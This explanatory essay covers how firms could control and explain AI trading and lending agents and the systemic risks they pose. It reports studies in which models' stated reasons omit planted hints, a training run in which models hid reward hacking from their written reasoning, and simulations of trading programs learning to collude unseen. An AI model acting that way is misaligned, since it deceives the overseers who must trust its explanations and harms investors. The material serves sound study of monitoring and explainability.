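Pre-trade limits carry over best because they don't depend on the reasons for an order. If the firm caps sales at £5 million a day, the agent cannot sell £40 million of water bonds this afternoon. If Knight had connected such a limit to its order system, the limit would have worked on Power Peg just as it would on an agent.

But the agent could still sell £5 million a day for eight days and reach the same £40 million. With a rating rule, the manager would see on the first day that there had been no downgrade, so the program was faulty. An agent's sale without a downgrade might be a mistake or the early warning the manager wanted, and the limit gives the firm a week to find out which.

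Regulators are adapting these limits to AI. According to Macfarlanes, ESMA expects firms in its briefing to consider whether trading signals come from non-deterministic technology, including generative AI, when they set their pre-trade controls. The briefing isn't binding, but it implies that a firm shouldn't just copy the limits from its old programs. An execution boundary, fixed software that blocks any action beyond set limits, can similarly restrict an agent's payments and messages.

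A kill switch will also cancel an agent's open orders, but someone or something has to decide when to use it. In its order, the SEC criticised Knight for not giving its engineers clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Such guidance is harder to write for an agent because the firm has no exact description of its normal behaviour. The firm could set a trigger based on results, such as a 2% loss in a day, but this would sometimes stop an agent that was selling for good reasons, and it would miss one that was slowly building a dangerous position. Some members of the Bank of England's consortium also worried that turning off a system could interrupt critical functions such as payments.

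### Weren't older models and human traders opaque too?

The neural networks that banks already used to score loans were also hard to interpret, which is a good reason to doubt that opacity is new. But a bank can learn a lot about how such a network behaves by testing it. A typical credit network receives the same types of input for each borrower, and once the bank stops training it, the same inputs normally give the same score. The bank can run it on 100,000 past loans, compare the scores with how the loans turned out, and set a cutoff. US guidance on model risk encourages this kind of check.

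These advantages come from the way the bank uses the network. A generative model could have most of them if the firm kept a fixed version, gave it a standard form to read, allowed only "sell" or "hold" as answers, and tested it on thousands of past cases. Its behaviour would still be a little less repeatable, and its training data might have included the test cases, which would make the results look too good. Some older machine-learning systems also share several of the agent's problems, because they choose their own trades and keep learning during use. The ESMA briefing therefore groups reinforcement learning and neural networks with generative AI as technologies that need extra care.

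Human traders raise some of the same problems as AI agents. Pension funds have long given people vague instructions such as "protect the fund from credit deterioration". A trader's explanation of a sale may be incomplete or wrong, and the same trader might decide differently on another day. Firms manage this through limits, supervision and separation of duties, without needing to know exactly how the trader thinks. RTS 6 extends the kill switch to orders from individual traders and requires firms to block traders from products they lack permission to trade. It would be unreasonable to ban agents just because they can't meet a standard of explanation that people don't meet either.

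Firms should supervise an agent more like a trader than a rule-based algorithm, but the controls on traders depend partly on people working at human speed. A supervisor can talk to a trader who places ten unusual orders in a morning. An agent could place them in a minute, on hundreds of accounts. During the flash crash, some firms went back to manual trading when their systems paused, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and their staff could keep up with only some of the securities.

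A firm is also more likely to notice changes in a person than in a model. A supplier's update can change a model's behaviour overnight, while a trader who has worked for the fund for ten years rarely changes so suddenly. A firm usually gives new traders small limits and watches them more closely. It could do the same with each new version of a model, if it knows about the update.

The distinction between rule-based and generative systems is partly a matter of degree, and depends on how much freedom a firm gives the model. It is clearest after something goes wrong. Knight could delete a piece of code and check that the fault had gone. If an agent sells the wrong bonds, the fund can rewrite the instruction, tighten the limits and run the case another thousand times, but it can't point to a rule that it fixed. If none of those runs produces a bad sale, it can conclude only that the error has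 probably become rare for that case and that version of the model.

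## Can a generative model's decision be explained at all?

A firm can explain part of a generative model's decision. It can change the inputs and run the model again to measure how much each input affected the decision. It can also ask the model to explain its decision, which takes little effort and produces a readable answer, but experiments show that these explanations sometimes omit the factor that decided the outcome. Nobody can yet translate the calculation inside a large model into reasons that a fund manager could use, although researchers made progress on this in 2026.

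### Dividing the decision among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input to a model a share of the credit for the output, often using Shapley values. In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated but contributed different amounts. The same method can divide credit for a model's output among the facts in a loan application.

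Suppose a model estimates the chance that a borrower will default. Its estimate is 10% before it receives any information about the applicant, 20% with only the applicant's income, and 30% with only the applicant's debts. With both, the estimate is 50%, so the two facts together add 40 percentage points.

Income adds 10 points if it comes first (from 10% to 20%), but 20 points if the model already has the debts (from 30% to 50%). The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

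income: ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (50 − 30) = 15 points

debts: ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (50 − 20) = 25 points

Low income alone would have raised the estimate by 10 points, and large debts alone by 20. The remaining 10 points come from the combination, since a low income is more dangerous for someone with large debts. The method splits those 10 points equally between income and debts.

With more inputs there are more orders to average over. If v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in a set S, and there are n inputs in total, the Shapley value of input i is

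φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is what i adds to those inputs. With two inputs, the first bracket is ½ for both sets, which gives the calculation above.

The values always add up to the whole change in the output, and an input that never affects the output gets zero. That makes them useful for a credit network with, say, 20 standard inputs. There are about a million sets of inputs to consider, but the network can score each one in a fraction of a second, and an analyst can get a good estimate from a random sample of orders. The analyst has to decide how to represent a missing input, because the network can't run with a blank where the income should be. The analyst might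 fill in the average income of all applicants, or the income of another applicant picked at random, and this choice can change the shares.

When a language model reads a 1,000-word news article, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of words to consider, a number with 302 digits. Sampling helps here too, so the bigger difficulty is that the words depend heavily on each other.

Suppose the water company's accounts contain the sentence "the company has not breached its loan terms". The pension fund's agent sells the bonds in 10% of runs when it reads the full sentence, and also when an analyst blanks out "breached" or both "not" and "breached". If the analyst blanks out only "not", the agent sells in 70% of runs. The Shapley value of "breached" is then ½ × (70 − 10) + ½ × (10 − 10) = 30 points, and that of "not" is −30 points. The 30 points for "breached" come entirely from the version without "not", which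 the company never wrote. A chart of these values would show "breached" as a strong reason to sell, even though the two words together made no difference to how often the agent sold.

The analyst could score whole documents instead. Ten documents can be combined in 1,024 ways, counting the empty set, and with 20 runs of each combination to average out chance, the fund would need 20,480 runs. At 50p a run, that is about £10,000 to explain one sale. The fund might learn that the accounts contributed 35 points and a newspaper article 12, which is useful, but it wouldn't learn what in the accounts mattered.

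An agent also chooses many of its own inputs. If the analyst withholds the newspaper article, the agent may run another search and read three documents that played no part in the original sale, so there is no fixed list of inputs to divide the credit among. The analyst could switch off the search tool and supply the original documents, but this would explain only the final step, not the earlier decisions about what to read. The analyst must also choose which number to explain, because "sell half" and "wait for the accounts" are not points on a scale. The same documents might get different shares of the credit depending on whether the analyst explains the chance of any sale or the average amount sold.

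### Changing one input

Someone who only wants to know whether one factor mattered doesn't need most of those runs. A counterfactual explanation describes what the model would have done if that factor had been different. A bank that uses logistic regression can produce one with a calculator, but with an agent, someone has to edit the input and rerun the agent many times.

Suppose the water company's accounts list 7% as the interest rate on its new debt. The fund makes a second version of the accounts with a rate of 5% and runs the agent 100 times on each. The agent sells in 82 runs at 7% and in 31 runs at 5%. The difference is 51 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points. So refinancing costs affect what this agent does, and the fund learned this without relying on anything the agent wrote.

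This is weaker evidence about the sale that already happened. If the percentages are exact, at most 31 of the 82 sales would have gone ahead at 5% anyway, so at least 51 of them, or 62%, depended on the higher rate. The sale the trustees asked about could be in either group, and running the agent more often won't show which.

Small effects take many runs to measure. The fund might need about 770 runs of each version to get the margin of error on a difference down to five percentage points.

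Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose two newspapers report that the regulator plans to fine the water company, and either report alone would lead the agent to sell. Removing either article alone changes nothing, so the tests would suggest that the fine was irrelevant. Shapley values do better here because they also cover the case where both articles are missing, and each article gets half the credit.

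It is difficult to change only one fact in a document. If an analyst changes the interest rate in one table but leaves the company's total interest bill as it was, the accounts no longer add up, and the agent may respond to the inconsistency instead of the rate. A careful analyst would change every figure that depends on the rate, and probably also the sentence in which the chairman calls borrowing expensive. But the test would then measure the combined effect of a dozen changes.

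Most decisions have many true counterfactuals. A bank that refused a loan might have approved it if the applicant had owed £4,000 less or earned £6,000 more. Somebody at the bank has to pick which one to mention, and could pick one that draws attention away from a factor the bank would rather not discuss.

### What the model writes about its own decision

This testing takes effort, and the agent has already supplied an explanation. The pension fund may have both the reasoning the agent wrote before the sell order and the paragraph about refinancing costs it wrote afterward. The later paragraph can't have caused the sale, but the earlier reasoning might have, because a model computes each new token from all the text so far, including its own. But that text also includes the accounts and the news articles, which can influence the order directly without being mentioned in the reasoning.

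To test whether a model's explanation is faithful, researchers ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is C." If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

A bank could do the same with loan files. Suppose it takes 1,000 applications that its model approves and adds a note to each saying that the branch manager has doubts about the applicant. The model then refuses 150 of them. When it runs again without the note, it refuses only 20, so the note probably accounts for about 130 of the refusals. If 60 of the 150 explanations mention the note and the others discuss only income and debts, more than half of the customers refused because of the note would get an explanation that left it out.

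*Lie to Me*, published in March 2026, reports hint tests on reasoning models from several families. The results depended heavily on whether the researchers looked at a model's written reasoning or its final answers. Mentions of the hint appeared in 93.0% of the written reasoning from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, but in none of its final answers. The figures were 97.8% and 5.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and 97.8% and 3.0% for Step-3.5-Flash. A fund that kept only the final answers from such a model would lose nearly all the evidence of the hint's influence. All three models came out before the spring of 2026, so the figures may not apply to the models firms buy now.

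Faithfulness is also hard to reduce to a single number. When the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to judge whether the tested models had acknowledged the hints, overall faithfulness was 69.7%. With a second method, which combined keyword searches with another language model, it was 82.6%. The two methods differed most, by 43 percentage points, on hints that invited the model to agree with someone. This may be partly because a model can mention a person's opinion without presenting it as the reason for its answer, and a judge has to decide whether that counts as acknowledging the hint.

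In every family, faithfulness was lower for hints that applied social pressure than for hints that involved breaking a rule. This matters for finance because office documents often apply social pressure. An email saying that the chief investment officer is nervous about water companies could easily end up among the agent's documents. If it contributed to the agent's decision to sell, the explanation might well mention only refinancing costs.

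Even a model that passed every hint test could write unfaithful explanations, because the test only checks whether the model mentions one influence that the tester planted and can't detect any others.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful without anyone intending it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, means scoring well without doing the task properly. According to a passage from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent,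 while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and its reasoning mentioned 89 of them. If the total grew by the same 26%, it took 126 at the end, of which the reasoning mentioned 80. Counting only the mentioned shortcuts would have shown a slight improvement, even though the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change. This was a small run, and Google did not use it for any production model.

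A bank could make the same mistake through deliberate training. To stop a model from using postcodes in loan decisions, its compliance team might mark down any reasoning that mentions them and train the model on those marks. The model may then just learn to leave postcodes out of its reasoning while still using them. The bank would do better to swap the postcodes in a few thousand files and count how many decisions change.

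In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend reading a model's written reasoning because it can reveal an intention to misbehave, although some misbehaviour will be missed. They also warn that this way of learning about a model may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest the visible reasoning of the newest models is becoming less informative.

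Written reasoning is still useful as a list of things to test. If the agent cites refinancing costs, the fund can change that number first and compare the effect with what the agent wrote. If the agent sells just as often at a refinancing rate of 5% as at 7%, that would be good evidence that the stated reason was not the real one, unless something else in the documents was enough to trigger the sale by itself.

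### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the calculation that produces a model's output. Much of it takes place in neurons, which in a language model are small units of arithmetic. Each neuron combines its inputs into a single number, its activation, which measures how strongly it responds to the text so far. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by this activation and adds the result to a running total that passes from layer to layer. After the last layer, the total determines the probability of each possible next token.

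Researchers trace how a model produced a particular word by looking for the neurons that contributed most to it, then switching some of them off to see whether the output changes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. One of its neurons adds the word "John" both when the text is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Someone who looked only at what activates the neuron might think it does two unrelated jobs, but it contributes the same thing to the output in both cases.

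Shone and Dunlap also traced how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still follow how the model recalled it.

The prospects for explaining a generative model's decisions are better than most researchers would have expected a few years ago. A well-known neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. If so, researchers can't interpret the network directly and have to train a second model that approximates an untangled version of it, then study that.

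In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped to find. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape common to cats and cars. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

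Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many of a neuron's weaker activations are included. Other work supports parts of the hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, found that researchers can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will activate.

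Some researchers doubt the optimistic conclusion. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% probably measure different things. A researcher might label most of the neurons in a model and still have little idea how they work together to produce a decision.

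The number of neurons involved is one reason for this. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of every 4,096 neurons in the active parts of one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models of different sizes, allowing the same rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

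The connections between neurons are also hard to interpret. Reading a network like a computer program would require reading its weights, the fitted numbers that determine how strongly each component affects another. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied weights that look like part of the program but contribute nothing useful or even make the model worse. For example, a large weight might join two components that are never active at the same time in real text. The model they studied has only one layer, while commercial models have dozens.

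Explaining the sale of the water bonds this way could involve more than a hundred million neuron activations. Suppose the agent's model has 40 layers and needs 320 neurons in each layer for every token. That makes 12,800 neurons per token, and 128 million activations for a run of 10,000 tokens, which an agent can easily reach in twenty steps. Many of them would concern grammar or number formatting. Software could filter those out and perhaps report that the neurons that contributed most to the word "sell" were those for debt, regulators and bad news.

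A useful explanation of an agent's decision to sell would give the manager a rule she could not have guessed, such as that the agent sells once a company's borrowing costs take up more than a third of its cash flow, or that it ignores the amount of cash in the bank. There may be no single neuron for such a rule, because it can result from thousands of neurons acting together. The quickest way to find the rule might still be to change an input, such as the borrowing costs, and run the agent again.

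If the fund rents a closed model over the internet, it can't see the neurons at all. Only the vendor can examine them, and at least one vendor has become less ambitious about explaining its models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on understanding models completely by breaking them into components. Over the past year it has turned to work that may improve safety within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

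### Who could use these explanations?

A customer whose bank has refused a loan usually wants to know what to change. A counterfactual works well for this, provided that the bank tests it before sending it to the customer. Suppose the bank drafts a letter promising a loan if the customer pays off £3,000 of debt. The bank makes that change in the file and runs the model 200 times, and the model approves the loan in only 140 runs. If the bank sent the letter anyway, the customer could repay the £3,000 and still have a 30% chance of another refusal. The bank should recommend a larger repayment or first make the model's answers more consistent. A Shapley value would be less useful, because a customer who learns that debt accounts for 25 points of the estimated risk still doesn't know how much to repay.

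The fund manager may have only minutes to decide whether to let the sale stand. The agent's paragraph may be good enough for that even if it isn't faithful. The manager can look up the refinancing costs in the accounts and judge whether they justify selling, much as the commentators judged AlphaGo's move. But before giving the agent a larger limit, the manager would want counterfactual tests on many companies, which staff could run overnight.

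Supervisors are more interested in patterns across many decisions, so they can make better use of tests that need thousands of cases. For example, a supervisor could ask a bank to plant a branch manager's doubts in a sample of loan files and report how often the model's explanations left them out.

Counterfactuals could also help if agents at thirty funds all sold water bonds at once and the supervisor suspected that the model had misread a new accounting rule. Several funds could run their agents on the original accounts and on a version restated under the old rule, with the same cash and debts. If the agents sold only when they read the accounts under the new rule, they would probably be responding to the presentation and not to the companies' finances. The supervisor would have diagnosed the error without knowing how the model works inside. But preparing the accounts and running the tests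 might take a day, and the agents could finish selling in minutes.

Interpretability tools are better suited to investigating a loss than to everyday management, because an investigator can spend weeks on a single case and doesn't need a complete theory of the model. The investigator may also be able to get the vendor's help. According to Lindsey, investigations of misbehaviour by AI systems often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context drove the decision. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further for a particular purpose. An investigator could try the same approach if a vendor had given a general model extra training on bond trading and the losses began soon afterwards.

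With a full record, the vendor can also replay the original decision instead of running a new one. It feeds the exact text of the run, including every token the agent produced, back into the same version of the model and recalculates the activations behind the sale. Because the software no longer has to pick any tokens, the results differ from the original only by small rounding differences. The investigator could then check whether neurons related to refinancing were active when the model produced the sell order, and whether the order changes if the vendor switches them off. The vendor can't replay the decision if the fund kept only the order and the paragraph that came after it.

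## How could one firm's unexplained decision harm the whole system?

An investigator who replays a decision learns about only one fund's sale. The market will probably absorb £40 million of water bonds without harm to anyone but the pension fund's members. The harm could spread if other firms' models make the same decision or if the sale forces other firms to react.

Before ChatGPT was released, Gensler and Bailey (2020) argued in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* that broad adoption of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) might over time make the financial system more uniform and more interconnected, and open gaps in regulation. Gensler later chaired the SEC and, according to MIT Sloan, warned that relying on a few basic models could cause another financial crisis. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, applied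 similar concerns to trading in a speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). As a thought experiment, not a description of the market at the time, he imagined neural networks that choose and carry out their own trading strategies.

### The arithmetic of acting together

Suppose 100 funds trade the same bonds every day. Each fund's daily net purchases average zero, with a standard deviation of £10 million. If the funds decide independently, most of their buying and selling cancels out. The more correlated their decisions are, the less cancels out.

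For N decisions that each have variance s² and a correlation of r with every other decision, the variance of the average is

s² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × r]

The variance of the sum of the funds' decisions contains N terms of s², one for each fund, and N × (N − 1) terms of r × s², one for each ordered pair of different funds. Dividing this variance by N² gives the formula.

With 100 funds and r = 0, the standard deviation of the average is 0.10s. With r = 0.3, it is about 0.55s. For the 100 funds' total, that means a rise from £100 million to about £554 million. If dealers can absorb £300 million of net selling in a day without a large fall in price, independent funds will exceed that about once in 740 trading days, or once in three years. Funds with a correlation of 0.3 will exceed it on about 29% of days. (Both figures assume that the total follows a bell curve.)

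Adding funds does little to steady the average, because it shrinks only the 1/N part of the formula. At r = 0.3, the average of 100 funds varies as much as the average of just over three independent ones, and with a million funds it would be hardly any steadier. With 100 funds, even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice between any two funds, more than doubles the standard deviation of the average, to 0.24s.

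The formula works the same way whatever causes the correlation. Funds may sell together because the water company is failing, or because their models share a flaw. They may also be herding, which means setting aside their own information to follow the others.

### How sales lead to more sales

If thirty funds' agents sell water bonds on the same afternoon and the price falls by 4%, the fall also affects firms that use no AI. For example, a hedge fund might have bought £100 million of the bonds with £20 million of its own money and £80 million of borrowed money. Its lender allows it to hold bonds worth up to five times its own money. After the fall, the bonds are worth £96 million and the fund's own money is down to £16 million, so it holds six times its own money. To get back to five times, it has to sell £16 million of bonds, a sixth of its holding, even if its manager is sure that the agents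 are wrong. Its sales lower the price again, and other borrowers reach their limits.

In its April 2025 report, the Bank of England describes fire sales of this kind and warns that AI could make them worse by leading firms to take increasingly correlated positions. How much harm they do depends on the market. A slump in water bonds would hurt their holders, but the Bank is more concerned about markets such as those for core government bonds, which are central to financing the rest of the economy.

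As firms adopt AI, r is likely to rise because many of them may use the same few vendor or open-source models, train their own models on the same data, or settle on very similar designs. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* that most institutions can't afford to build the most advanced models and will have to buy from a handful of vendors. They call the result a risk monoculture, in which a common view of risk pushes even pension funds and hedge funds, which invest for different purposes, towards similar decisions.

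Hall argues that competition moves money to the trading strategy that performs best, so if neural networks outperform people, the people lose their capital and leave the market. As more money enters one strategy, its profits shrink, and firms have to borrow more to keep up their returns. Hall saw something like this as a young trader in the 1990s, when banks and hedge funds hired mathematicians to copy the methods of the hedge fund LTCM. After the Russian crisis of 1998, LTCM nearly collapsed and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. The episode shows that this route to a crisis is real, but also that it doesn't require AI.

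### The same mistake in many loan books

Lending can go wrong in the same way, but much more slowly. Twenty banks might each lend £10 billion to small businesses, using credit models built on the same component. The models estimate that 2% of the loans will default, but the true figure is 5%. If a bank loses half of each loan that defaults, it expects to lose £100 million but loses £250 million. Together, the twenty banks lose £3 billion more than they allowed for when they priced the loans.

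If the banks' errors were independent, some would be too cautious and others too generous, and losses would be unlikely to hit all of them at once. If they share an error, they all lend too cheaply and discover it in the same recession. According to the Bank of England's report, losses at several large firms could then make banks cut lending to everyone, including sound businesses, or cause a wider loss of confidence. The report compares this with the 2008 crisis, when collective mispricing of risk helped fuel a debt bubble.

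Few occasions so far would have exposed such an error in a generative model. Adrian (2026) says in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* that the central question for supervisors is how AI lending systems will perform in a credit downturn, because a model that works well in normal times may behave differently once defaults rise.

A workshop of the Bank of England and FCA's AI Consortium distinguished between visible and invisible risks of contagion. According to the Bank's minutes of the June 2026 meeting, fast contagion might unfold visibly within minutes of an outage at an AI provider. Slow contagion might come from correlated errors that spread gradually and become apparent only when someone compares firms. These were members' views, not the policy of either authority.

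Comparing the twenty banks may not reveal the error, though. They would all put the default rate at about 2%, and a supervisor might find the agreement reassuring. To spot the error, the supervisor would need a bank that used a different model, or loans that had already gone bad. The supervisor would also have to know that the models shared a component, which may be difficult if the banks bought them from different vendors. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, note that thousands of companies use AI models that trace back to a very small number of providers.

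### Minutes to run, a day to diagnose

When a shock hits, a bank must either run, by selling risky assets and withdrawing funding, or stay. This choice is central to Danielsson and Uthemann's account of crises. Suppose a bank's agent manages £1 billion of bonds. Selling them now would lose £30 million. Keeping them would cost nothing if the shock passes, but £300 million if it turns into a crisis. On average, running is cheaper if the chance of a crisis is above 10%.

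That chance depends on what other banks do. If they all stay, it may be 2%, so this bank should stay too. If half of them are selling, it may be 40%, and this bank should sell before prices fall further. Economists call decisions like these strategic complements, because each bank that sells gives the others more reason to sell. The same shock can therefore end with everyone staying or everyone selling, depending on what each bank expects the others to do.

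AI agents could absorb a shock or amplify it. If they stay in the market, they may buy what frightened people are selling. If they run, each does best by running first, and Danielsson and Uthemann think a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. They expect AI to lower volatility and fatten the tails, giving markets more calm days but worse crises. An authority that watched only the calm days might conclude that AI had made the system safer. This argument is theoretical, and no crisis has yet tested it.

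Flash crashes offer limited evidence that one firm's decision could harm the whole system. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that their impact has been small so far, because prices recovered quickly and only a few institutions were involved, but worry that AI will make other parts of the financial system react just as fast. Adrian has a similar concern about markets where trading is less centralised, such as private credit. Exchanges have circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large price move, but these may work less well where firms trade directly with each other.

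Deposits could also move faster. Banks have to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. A bank with £50 billion of deposits might hold £5 billion, assuming 10% of deposits would leave over the month. If customers' AI agents move that 10% in an afternoon, the bank can pay, but it has nothing left for the next morning and has had no time to raise more. Each agent may have done what its owner wanted by finding a better interest rate. Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee concluded in November that such pressures could arise even when individual systems pursue their intended objectives.

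Unexplained decisions are more dangerous when trading is fast, because testing the agents to find the cause might take a day. The authorities would have to decide whether to stop trading before they knew if the agents had misread the accounts. Stopping it might keep investors from selling bonds that really were losing value, but letting it continue might allow a misreading to bankrupt a sound company's lenders.

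### Firms that stop trading

A firm can also harm the system by switching its model off. Hall describes a 2014 experiment in which researchers changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a neural network then identified it as a gibbon with great confidence. Hall asks whether a tiny change in market prices could similarly flip a trading model from "buy" to "strong sell". Anyone can see that the network is wrong about the photograph, but it would be extremely difficult for a person to tell whether the trading model had made an error or found something important in the prices that people couldn't see.

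Unexplained decisions matter most at market-makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell so that investors can trade when they want to. Suppose ten market-makers are each willing to buy £6 million of a bond in the next hour, and funds want to sell £45 million. The market-makers can buy all of it. Then one firm's model cuts the price it offers by 8%. The head of the trading desk can't tell whether the model is responding to trouble at the company that issued the bond or has broken, so the firm makes the safest choice for itself and switches the model off. If the same thing happens at three other firms, the remaining six will buy only £36 million. The price falls, and the fall may make the six doubt their own models.

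Something similar happened in the flash crash of 2010, when automated systems paused so that staff could check the situation. But those staff could look up which condition had caused the pause. If nobody can find out why a model cut its price, it is not obvious when it would be safe to switch the model back on. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Hall returned to the subject in November and said that trading agents could threaten liquidity provision, the market-makers' job, among other things.

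Doubt can also spread from one firm to others without any trading between them. If the pension fund's agent makes an absurd sale that nobody can explain, every other firm using the same model has to ask whether its own agent would do the same. Cecchetti and colleagues argue that unexpected behaviour by a model, or the discovery of a flaw in it, could trigger a run on positions firms took on its advice. They also cite research showing that after a mistake, people lose trust in algorithms faster than in other people.

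A good explanation would limit the damage. If the vendor could show that the model misreads accounts in which negative numbers appear in brackets, a firm could check the few positions that depended on such accounts. Without that explanation, it might be prudent for the firm to cut every position that relied on the model, at the same time as the vendor's other customers. Switching the model off may not be safe either. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, shares the worry of some AI Consortium members that a shutdown could itself be disruptive.

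### Collusion that nobody arranged

Trading programs might also learn to cooperate at investors' expense. Suppose two market-makers each earn £10,000 a day while both keep a wide gap between their buying and selling prices. If one narrows its gap, it takes the other's customers and earns £18,000 that day. The other then narrows its own gap, and both earn £4,000 a day from then on. The first market-maker gains £8,000 once but loses £6,000 every day afterwards, so after two days of lower profits it is £4,000 worse off than if it had kept the wide gap. A program that learns what is profitable by trial and error may settle on the wide gap, even though nobody told it to collude and it never exchanged a message with its rival.

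Hall cites a simulation by the economists Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which AI traders learned to collude in a similar way. Their collusion made prices less informative and the market less liquid. A less liquid market has higher trading costs, which aren't a crisis in themselves, but it is also less able to absorb a wave of selling.

Hall's more alarming possibility is that a program learns it makes the most money when markets are unstable. It would then have an incentive to make a shock worse, and this might not show on a normal day. Human traders can have the same incentive, and market abuse law exists partly to deter them. But investigators usually prove collusion between people with emails or recorded calls. If programs learn to collude, there might be no such evidence, because according to the Bank of England's report, this could happen without managers intending it or knowing about it.

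This route seems the least likely of the five for the generative models that firms use today, because it requires programs that keep adjusting to each other over many rounds of trading. A language model with fixed parameters can adjust only through the records of past trades that the firm gives it. Hall is also cautiously optimistic that developers could train models to respect a market's rule book.

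### What opacity adds

Most of these problems can occur with models that everyone understands. The crash of 1987 happened with programs that people could read, and if twenty banks used the same logistic regression containing the same error, they would all misprice their loans in the same way.

If funds follow readable rules, however, a supervisor can work out the danger in advance. Suppose 100 funds each have a written rule to sell 5% of their shares once the market has fallen by 10%. The supervisor can collect the rules and add up the sales. With agents, the supervisor would get 100 sets of instructions to "reduce holdings whose credit quality is getting worse". Nobody can estimate r from these documents, because two funds with identical instructions might use models that rate the same water company differently, and funds with different instructions might use the same model and sell in the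 same minute. A Bank of England staff blog quoted in Axios' *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability* (2023) similarly said that if several firms traded with opaque models, neither they nor their supervisors could easily predict the effect on markets.

The alternative is to measure r from what the agents do. One firm can't do this alone, because it sees only its own trades. Even two firms that shared a year of daily data could not distinguish a correlation of 0.05 from zero, because the margin of error would be about 0.12. A supervisor with the trades of all 100 funds could detect it much more easily, because at r = 0.05 their combined trades would swing about 2.4 times as much as if the funds traded independently. This is a good argument for the comparison across firms that the AI Consortium's workshop discussed.

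But a correlation measured in calm markets may not hold in a crisis. Suppose r is 0.02 on 99 days out of 100 and jumps to 0.8 on the other. The average is just under 0.03, so a supervisor using the earlier figures would expect the funds' total to have a standard deviation of about £194 million. On the bad day it would be about £896 million. Danielsson argues that such changes are typical because the way firms and authorities react to stress stays hidden until it arrives. Crises also provide very little data to learn from. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, cite a database in which a typical developed country has a systemic crisis only once in 43 years, and each crisis differs from the last in its details.

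There is some evidence against this pessimism. *AI could spot next financial crisis*, an article from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes a model that Coppola and Clayton trained on 14 years of data about investors' holdings. Although the data ended in 2019, the model accurately predicted how investors traded in the crash of 2020, so behaviour in a crisis is at least partly predictable from earlier data. But if the 14 years were consecutive, they included the crisis of 2008, and the investors were mostly institutions whose habits change slowly. A fund that replaces its model twice a year might have no lasting habits on which to base a prediction.

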